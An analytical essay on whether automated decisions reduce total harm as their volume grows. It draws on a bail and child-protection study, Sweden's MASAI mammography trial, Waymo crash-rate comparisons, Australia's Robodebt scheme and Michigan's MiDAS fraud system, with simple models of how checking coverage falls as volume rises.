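Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm complement each other. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they used the trial data to estimate a best case for that arrangement. Workers using the algorithm compared favourably with that best case, but the estimates for child harm are imprecise. The evidence that workers did better with the algorithm than without it is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

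### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that procedure or to reading supported by AI, which scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

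This is a direct test of lighter human checking. The main outcome, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*, was the number of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these cancers were already visible on the mammogram and others grew later, so their number is an imperfect but useful measure of missed cases.

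| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

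Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. A programme that uses the same approach should save almost half of its reading work without a large increase in missed cancers, but it is still unclear whether it would miss fewer.

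The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers found at screening is weaker evidence of fewer missed cancers than it looks. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen to 78.4%, because the extra detections count in both the numerator and the denominator. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treating them is a harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

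Studies without randomisation found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI, false positives in Denmark's programme fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings while cancer detection rose. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and slightly fewer women were called back.

The remaining worry is about cancers in the examinations that only one radiologist reads. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 45% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings (interval cancers). A newer version did no better on these, although it gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening. Under the Swedish procedure, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. It is uncertain whether a second reader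 would have found them, because the existing procedure had missed them.

### Driverless cars, mile for mile

Driving doesn't divide naturally into separate decisions, so researchers measure volume in miles and the error rate in crashes per mile, usually regardless of who was at fault. Nobody can review a turn before it takes effect. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and publishes its mileage, while most competitors publish little or nothing.

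*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo puts its rate of crashes with a reported injury at 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places, a reduction of 82%. At intersections it had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

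The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an outside check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and counted the crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. This matters because companies reported even trivial scrapes, while IIHS estimates in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

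The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that figure comes from two crashes. There were no deaths, which is weak evidence about fatal crashes because human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include other companies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another car's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

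### Objections to the human benchmark

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car "safe", and that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would also be legitimate. But the average is the right benchmark for total harm if robotaxis replace an average mix of drivers. If they mostly replace professional drivers, or careful people in new cars, the gain is smaller. Insurance claims suggest the gain is still large compared with new cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

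A second problem is that the human crash rate depends on where the humans were driving. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS study does neither, and its San Francisco area extends to Oakland. Waymo's crash rate is also higher in its own figures than in the IIHS study, because Waymo counts minor alleged injuries that the IIHS coders excluded. The two studies thus reach almost the same percentage from very different numbers. Comparing Waymo's figure of 0.67 with the IIHS human rate of 1.49 still gives a 55% reduction, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it includes minor injuries only in Waymo's rate.

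About 48% of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes injury. A rough calculation from the IIHS counts suggests that adjusting for empty cars reduces Waymo's advantage per mile but leaves most of it. If crashes of unknown severity count as injuries, Waymo's injury rate was 75% below the human rate. It would have been about 66% below if all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with somebody on board.

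### How many extra miles would cancel the gain

If crashes per mile fall by a share r and the average crash is no worse, total harm stays the same when mileage is multiplied by

1 / (1 − r)

If the rate per mile falls by 80%, miles must rise fivefold (1/0.2) to cancel the gain. The break-even is about 3.1 times the original mileage for the IIHS figure of 68%, and about 5.6 times for Waymo's 82%.

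Raw crash counts cannot show which side of that line a city is on. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9.1 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. Its rate of police-reportable crashes fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles, but the number of crashes rose from 16 to 47. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) would class this pattern as "mitigating" because exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure falls. The label does not depend on whether total harm went up. Human drivers would have had about 161 crashes over the same 40 million miles, so the 47 crashes are a large improvement if Waymo's cars replaced human driving, but they are additional crashes if those miles would not otherwise have been driven.

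Some robotaxi miles replace human driving, and others add to it. At an 80% lower crash rate, 100 million robotaxi miles produce as many crashes as 20 million human-driven miles, so total crashes fall as long as more than a fifth of robotaxi miles replace human-driven ones. The rest can be trips that people would have made on foot or by bus, trips they would not have made at all, or empty driving between passengers. This assumes that the extra traffic does not make other drivers crash more often. Teoh and colleagues warn that if robotaxis add to traffic, they could reduce or even reverse the population-level benefit of carrying fewer people at risk.

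Empty running is an inherent part of the service. If half of the miles were empty, each passenger mile would take two vehicle miles, and an 80% reduction per vehicle mile would become a 60% reduction per passenger mile. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so a comparison with them would be more favorable to the service.

### What happens when decisions become cheaper

In the courts, the Colorado child protection office and the Swedish trial, the number of decisions depended on arrests, hotline calls and screening invitations, not on the software. The researchers judged the results by missed court dates, hospital visits and later cancers, rather than by whether the software had followed its own rules. In child protection and breast screening, people still made the decisions and had information or skills that the software lacked. Driverless cars are also judged by measured outcomes,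 but people don't make the driving decisions, and nothing outside the software sets how many there are. Waymo's cumulative mileage grew from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later.

The number of decisions may not stay stable where automation saves money or labour. The child protection tool did not significantly shorten the teams' discussions, so the county gained no capacity to consider more families. In breast screening, however, 44% less reading per woman means the same radiologists could read mammograms for about 79% more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines recommend extending screening to women in their forties and early seventies, so there is already demand for that capacity.

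If the false-positive rate stayed at 1.5%, a programme that used all of the saved time to screen more women would go from 1,500 false alarms among 100,000 women to about 2,700 among 179,000. It would also find cancers in previously unscreened women, which may well be worth the extra false alarms. But the trial compared two ways of reading mammograms from the same population, so it can't show whether to screen younger women, among whom cancer is rarer and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

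## Robodebt: the number of decisions rises

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Officials compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the earnings employers had reported to the tax office, and treated many of the differences as debts. Nearly all of these decisions added to the total number made, because they concerned files that officers had previously left alone.

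The department in charge of Robodebt never showed that the automated debts were more accurate than those its officers had calculated by hand, and its own 2014 analysis suggested they were less accurate. Robodebt is not an example of a more accurate system causing harm just because it made more decisions.

### How officers checked mismatches by hand

The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight because the law ties each payment to that fortnight's income. The tax office usually had only the annual earnings and job dates reported by each employer. If a recipient had reported less to Centrelink than the employer had reported to the tax office, Centrelink might have overpaid them.

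*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, describes how the department handled the 300,000 or so of these mismatches that the comparison produced each year. The department ranked them by risk, using the size of the discrepancy and the time the person had spent on benefits, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. The department did not investigate the other 280,000 because doing so by hand would have cost too much.

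An officer first asked the person for payslips and, if these did not settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the actual earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. Spreading an annual figure evenly over the period was a last resort, and the department's guidelines warned that it could give the wrong answer if income varied or the job lasted only part of the year. Officers could also clear up false alarms, such as when someone had declared a job under the employer's trading name but the tax record used the company name.

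### What the automated system did

The department launched its online system in July 2016 and extended it widely that September. For most people it worked as follows:

1. The department sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address. It showed the tax office's figures and asked the person to "confirm" them online within 21 days. Until January 2017 the letter contained no telephone number for the team that handled these cases.
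2. Someone who went online could correct the figures or enter their pay for each fortnight. They might need payslips from jobs they had left six years earlier, and the department no longer asked employers for the missing records.
3. If the person did not respond to the letter or a reminder, left gaps, or simply accepted the annual figure, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the dates of employment. This is *income averaging*.
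4. The software calculated the benefit that the person should have received on that income and sent a debt notice for any difference. If the person had not responded, it also added a 10% recovery fee.
5. If the person did not pay or agree to a repayment plan, the department could refer the debt to a collection agency. It also recovered money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

Many people triggered averaging without knowing it. One complainant, a casual security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S, confirmed his total annual income because the figure was correct. He was then told he owed A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero. Others had moved house and first heard of their debt from a collection agency.

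In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and other members of the Ombudsman's staff identify two departures from the manual process. The department made recipients collect the old pay data, and it used averages where those data were missing. They call the use of averages fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to obtain payroll records. Dropping that slow step let the department decide far more cases but made its decisions less reliable, because the step had established what people had earned.

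The fault lay in the averaging rule, so staff who applied it by hand got the same wrong answers as the software. In an interim phase from July 2015, officers worked through 100,000 mismatches by hand under the new approach, averaging the tax data themselves when people did not respond. Averaging continued after the department redesigned the system in February 2017, although a staff member then had to take a manual step before it could produce a debt.

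### Projected and actual volume

The department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in the 2016–17 financial year, 39 times the old annual number. This projection is the most widely quoted figure for the scheme's size. The system was sending about 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases officers had previously investigated in a year.

There were far fewer debts. *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, by the next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe (2019), includes figures for completed reviews that ended in a debt.

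| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Each year before July 2015 | Mismatches that officers investigated | about 20,000 |
| Interim phase from July 2015 | Mismatches that officers investigated | 100,000 |
| July 2016 to June 2017 | Interventions that the department projected | 783,000 |
| July 2016 to January 2017 | Completed reviews that ended in a debt | 136,722 |
| February 2017 to October 2018 | Completed reviews that ended in a debt | 253,394 |

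If about 80% of the old investigations ended in a debt, officers had been raising about 16,000 of these debts a year. The last two rows add up to 390,116 debts in 28 months, or about 167,000 a year. By this estimate, the number of debts rose roughly tenfold, far less than 39-fold.

The added cases were also lower-risk than the earlier ones. The department had always started with the riskiest files. It took the next 100,000 riskiest in the interim phase and released all the rest into the online system from July 2016. Glenn warned that a larger share of the remaining files might not involve debts, as happens when the base rate is lower.

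### A worked example of income averaging

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the financial year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. The job then ends, and the person claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. But the employer records the job as lasting all year. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits.

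The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Under a simplified, invented test, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,850, and the recovery fee would raise the demand to A$6,435, even though the annual income total is correct and the person owes nothing.

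Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in almost this position. She had worked full-time for the first six months of a financial year and then received a student payment, but the department averaged her earnings over the whole year. In another case from Glenn's report, Ms H had left her job in November 2010, but the tax record showed her working there until the following June. Her debt of A$5,874.53 also fell to zero.

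Correct employment dates would have prevented the error in the worked example, but they do not help when pay varies during a job. Under the same simplified test, someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and A$2,400 in the next should receive A$500 and then nothing. Averaging gives A$1,200 for each fortnight, enough to cancel both payments, so the software would wrongly bill the person for A$500.

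Averaging can also understate a debt. If a person earns nothing in one period and A$400 in the next, the correct benefits total A$850, but averaging gives A$900 and would miss A$50 of any overpayment. Glenn found that averaging helped some people and overstated the debts of others.

Steady earnings were rare among the people affected. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the later Royal Commission (a public inquiry) and summarised his results in The Conversation. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The figure was about 5% for those on the main unemployment and student payments, and 5% to 10% for those on parenting payments. Whiteford writes that most people whose income varied had large variations. More than 80% had periods when their income differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

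These figures show that very few recipients had the even income that averaging assumed. They do not mean that 95% of Robodebt debts were wrong, because they cover everyone on these payments who had earnings, and people who supplied all their payslips avoided averaging.

### The disputed 20%

The department said about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt after review. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Glenn rejected that description because a similar share of contacts had ended without a debt under the manual process (17% in 2007–08 and 25.5% in 2009–10). He considered it reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy.

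Glenn was right that the 20% was not the share of debts that were wrong. A letter asking for an explanation is not yet a debt, and a person who can explain the discrepancy has not necessarily suffered much harm. But 20% of 20,000 investigations is 4,000 needless contacts a year, and 20% of the projected 783,000 is about 157,000. Recipients also had to do more to respond to each contact than before, because the department had stopped collecting the evidence itself.

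More seriously, the 20% figure counted every debt as a success, even if the debt was wrong. Suppose 100 people receive letters and 30 of them owe nothing. If all 30 respond with payslips, 30% of letters lead to no debt. If ten of them never see the letter and the system gives them debts by averaging, the figure falls to 20%, and the system appears more accurate because it has made ten more wrongful decisions.

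In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not contact the department after its first letter, and half of those who made contact chose to use the tax office's data. So at most about a fifth of the people in the pilot supplied other figures.

The Department of Human Services had better evidence on accuracy from 2014, when it compared debts calculated by averaging with manual results and found that just over 95% differed (Attorney-General's Department, *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report*, 2023). That percentage does not show how many debts were too high, or by how much. When Glenn asked for such an estimate in 2017, the department replied that it had never made one.

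Averaging played a part in 52% to 66% of debts between 2017–18 and 2019–20. If the 95% figure also held for those debts, about 50% to 63% of all debts in those years were for the wrong amount. This estimate is rough because some of those debts used averaging for only part of the period.

After the February 2017 redesign, the share of people who received a letter but had no debt raised against them rose from 20% to about 48%. The extension into lower-risk files probably contributed. Other changes may have too, since staff now telephoned people who had not responded, and the department suspended averaging in many unfinished reviews for six months. If the 48% applies to the letters behind the 253,394 debts raised from February 2017 to October 2018, about 234,000 letters led to no debt. Glenn had written that he would be concerned if the no-debt share were significantly higher than under the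 manual process.

### Why so few debts were corrected

Recipients could ask for a reassessment at any time. Manthorpe found that, before Glenn's report, the department had reduced or cancelled about 16% of debts after people contacted it. After the report, the figure was about 8%. He attributed the fall to more careful selection of cases and a slower rollout. But like any count of successful appeals, these figures are weak evidence that errors fell.

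Few people asked for a formal review, even when the department invited them to. It wrote to 114,653 people with earlier debts to explain their review rights; 4,857 got in touch and 707 (0.6%) requested a review. In the 2015 pilot, only about 2% of people appealed, but reviewers changed the decision in seven of the first eight reviews they completed, mostly because of slight miscalculations.

Successful challenges corrected individual debts but left income averaging in place. In March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, ruled that averaging gave too little evidence to support a debt. The department did not appeal, so the ruling stood for that one person, but the department kept averaging other people's income. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, raised concerns in early 2016 and wrote to its head in January 2017. The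 Royal Commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns.

### The court case and the Royal Commission

Amato brought her case in the Federal Court in June 2019. By October, the government's lawyers had advised that it had no properly arguable defence. In November, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income and admitted that doing so was unlawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, also dates the court's finding to late 2019. The government closed the scheme in June 2020.

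The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in July 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. The Act requires a calculation from actual fortnightly income, so a demand based only on an average was unlawful even if the person had been overpaid.

The measured error rate therefore depends almost entirely on the standard used. The software made few mistakes under the department's own rule, and Glenn accepted the debts as accurate "based on the information which is available". But about 95% of averaged debts had the wrong amount when checked against a full manual calculation, and every debt that rested on averaging alone was wrong under the law.

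Glenn did not have a fair chance to apply the legal standard. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. During Glenn's investigation, officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false assurance that the process had since changed to address the concerns. Ministers and officials then cited Glenn's report to defend the scheme for two more years.

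The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, including that agencies make the rules behind automated decisions available to outside experts and that a public body have the power to audit such systems. An outside audit that compared the debts with payroll records could have exposed the fault early, because a single rule caused it across the whole caseload.

### The total harm

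Justice Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The average claim was about A$4,070 per person and the average recovery about A$1,970.

In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. That November it settled a class action by agreeing to repay the A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. Documents released by the Royal Commission later prompted two members of the class action to try to reopen the settlement. They argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

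The two sides agreed on a second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that it is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier payments, including A$475 million in compensation, and that about 125,000 people have registered. People whose money the government took can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who suffered because of a debt but lost no money can receive A$1,000. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness.

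Services Australia, the department's successor, expects the fixed payments to be made by March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026. The individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped the practice. Refunds this late reduce the final financial loss but do not count towards the catch rate.

Much of the harm was not financial. In Glenn's report, a woman he calls Ms C received a demand for A$4,386.09, a debt that an officer later recalculated as A$507.55. She spent hours on the phone to Centrelink. She wrote to the minister that she had lost her job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts.

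Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving demands under the scheme. The Commission learned of a third death that appeared to result from one of the letters, and was confident there had been others. Nobody knows how many, because the department had no figures and such deaths are hard to attribute. The 2026 settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death.

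A full comparison of total harm before and after would need an error rate for the old manual debts, which nobody has published. But total harm clearly rose, because the number of debts increased about tenfold and officers no longer looked for the evidence that would have prevented many errors. In many cases, averaging also replaced a calculation from actual earnings, which made errors more common. The first three of the offset claim's four premises therefore fail.

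### The overpayments that nobody had examined

Ministers defended the scheme as a way to recover taxpayers' money, and part of their argument was sound. Recipients had a legal duty to report their income, and the department had been leaving about 280,000 mismatches a year unexamined. Some of these must have been real overpayments, which a count of wrongful debts leaves out. Glenn also accepted that protecting public money was a legitimate purpose.

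His report includes six complainants whose debts officers recalculated after looking at further evidence.

| Person | First debt (A$) | Recalculated debt (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ms B | 1,441.64 | 267.51 |
| Ms C | 4,386.09 | 507.55 |
| Ms D | 2,203.24 | 332.21 |
| Ms G | 2,914.20 | 610.07 |
| Ms H | 5,874.53 | 0 |
| Mr S | 3,777.43 | 0 |
| Total | 20,597.13 | 1,717.34 |

Four of the six still owed something, so for them the mismatch had pointed to a real overpayment. But the total fell by 92%. These people had complained, so their debts were probably more overstated than most. The 2026 settlement also reflects that some debts were real. It pays nothing to people whose debts the department had calculated from income details they supplied themselves.

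The real overpayments did not cover the cost of finding them. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion and achieved an estimated A$406 million. It spent about A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, a net loss of A$565 million before any allowance for the harm to recipients. Some of that spending went on ending the scheme, so the accounts would have looked better if it had continued, but only because the government would have kept money it had no right to collect. By June 2026 the total cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

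The government could have examined more mismatches without averaging, by sending the same letters and raising a debt only where payslips or payroll records supported one. That would have cost more per case, so officers would have reached fewer of the low-risk files, where there was less to recover. From July 2019 the department began to use Single Touch Payroll, a system in which employers report wages to the tax office each time they pay their staff. With a record of each payday, an agency has much less reason to guess a fortnight's income from an annual total.

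## Checking by people when decisions multiply

Robodebt could expand because the department stopped looking for payroll records and left recipients to prove what they had earned. If it had kept that step, its officers' time would have limited how many cases it could process. Most offices that automate face the same limit.

### How coverage falls as volume grows

Suppose that staff pick a share f of decisions at random, and that a check finds and corrects an error with probability q. If e is the error rate of all decisions before checking, the error rate afterwards is

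e(1 − fq)

The catch rate is fq, the share of decisions checked (f) times the share of errors a check finds (q), provided that the check comes before the error does most of its damage. Higher volume reduces f, since staff who could check all of 20,000 cases can check only 2.5% of 800,000. In the invented example below, software makes a fifth as many errors per decision as clerks did, and checking finds 80% of the errors in the cases checked.

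| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 800,000 |
| Error rate before checking | 10% | 2% |
| Errors before checking | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Decisions checked | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors caught | 1,600 | 320 |
| Error rate after checking | 2% | 1.96% |
| Errors left | 400 | 15,680 |

After checking, the software has almost no advantage per decision, and 39 times as many errors remain as before. Hiring more checkers would help, but even if they checked all 800,000 decisions, 3,200 errors would remain, eight times as many as before.

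Checkers can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn a share g of the correct decisions they check, the error rate after checking becomes e(1 − fq) + (1 − e)fg, and checking reduces errors only if eq is larger than (1 − e)g. With q at 80%, g must stay below 8.9% when 10% of decisions are wrong, and below 1.6% when 2% are. A reviewer who improved the clerks' work could therefore make the software's decisions worse. This may explain why about nine in ten of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have done.

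### Checking the doubtful cases first

When staff check decisions at random, most of the decisions they check are right. An office that can rank cases by how doubtful they are can catch more errors by checking the most doubtful ones. If c is the share of all errors that fall among the checked cases, the error rate after checking is e(1 − cq). With random checking, c equals f. If the most doubtful 2.5% of the automated decisions contain 40% of the errors, the same staff catch 5,120 errors instead of 320. The Swedish breast screening trial used such a ranking, and a second radiologist read only the examinations that the software scored highest.

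Having staff check only the doubtful cases fails when the software's errors aren't marked as doubtful. A faulty rule gives the same firm answer every time, so its errors may be among the cases that look most certain. If the doubtful 2.5% of cases contained only 1% of the errors, staff would catch more by checking the same number of cases at random. Someone also has to act on the warnings. Knight Capital's systems produced automated warnings before its 2012 trading loss, but nobody acted on them.

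Even a small random sample can expose a faulty rule. OMB.report's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, a copy of a US Labor Department document, requires each state to investigate at least 150 unemployment benefit denials of each of three types a year, contacting claimants and employers again. If a rule makes 5% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 150 has less than a one in 2,000 chance of including none of them. That chance is practically the same whether the office makes 20,000 or 800,000 decisions. Volume is therefore a much smaller obstacle to finding errors that share a cause than to correcting errors that occur independently. But the reviewer has to judge the case by something other than the faulty rule, and someone has to be willing to switch the rule off.

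### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a fully automated case went through these steps:

1. The software found a mismatch between the wages an employer had paid and the benefits a person had claimed, and sent the person a questionnaire.
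2. The person had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If no reply came, the software recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the person ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also denied any intent.
3. The software sent notices demanding the benefits back plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest. The agency then took the money from tax refunds and, if necessary, wages.

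MiDAS issued findings of deliberate deception but had no way to assess intent. The consulting firm CSG had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let it issue decisions itself. CSG had also advised redesigning the questionnaire to make clear that a reply was required, but the new form did not warn people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

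Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined nearly all the findings from the 22 months they had been in use. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
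| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17 (2016) reported. If all of those cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest. In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl, a law professor who represented claimants, applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, but the final review implies about 70% for the two groups together. Kohl also writes that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two preceding decades.

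Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. Others had earned their wages in weeks when they were not claiming, but their employer had reported only a total for the quarter. In May 2017, partway through its review of cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. The US Labor Department had since disallowed the practice. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to provide. Some of these people may have claimed dishonestly, but the agency lacked adequate evidence.

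The review did not include fraud findings from before MiDAS, so it doesn't show the error rate of the staff the software replaced, though theirs is very unlikely to have been higher. Michigan is therefore a poor example of accurate software doing more harm because it makes more decisions, since inaccurate findings, a much larger number of findings and weak checking all increased the harm.

### What the investigators added

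The investigators at first appear very effective. If 85 of every 100 cases they received were false accusations, they would have had to drop about 73 of those, and none of the 15 sound cases, to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. That would make q about 86%.

The two groups probably differed from the start, however, because the agency did not choose cases for investigators at random. People who had moved house and never saw the questionnaire would tend to get an automatic finding, while a reply or a complaint from an employer gave an investigator information to work with. The agency also reviewed most of the automated cases in 2016 and the others mainly in 2017, and may not have applied exactly the same standard in both years. These differences could account for much of the gap. Nobody has published the number of accusations that investigators dropped.

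How much staff investigated is unclear. The court found that staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the software, so they too had to find fraud when someone failed to reply. One claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved and did not receive the questionnaires. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against her. But each change of status in her file was marked as automatic, and the changes had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

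Examiners working from the agency's own files could not have spotted some errors, because they would have lacked the same facts that MiDAS did. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, which meant that it often accused people without all the information it needed.

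### Penalties, rulings and the settlement

The penalty made each false accusation much more expensive than a mistaken overpayment notice. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty. According to Kohl, Michigan's maximum penalty of 400% was by far the highest in the country, and the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The legislature later cut the penalty to 100% and banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

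Under a settlement in a separate federal lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. The review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Claims for further compensation took much longer. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited a possible class action to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Four of the court's seven justices held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process. Two dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older balancing test, under which these claimants could not have sued for damages.

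The state then settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 eligible people lost a combined $5.16 million or so. They get that money back and share another $3 million equally, about $940 each, with extra for hardship. Lawyers receive about $6.6 million in fees. The state's review had covered 49,910 people, so only a small minority of those accused could share in the settlement.

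The supervisors who ran the system did not have to pay because a federal appeals court ruled that they had not violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Child benefit suspensions in the UK

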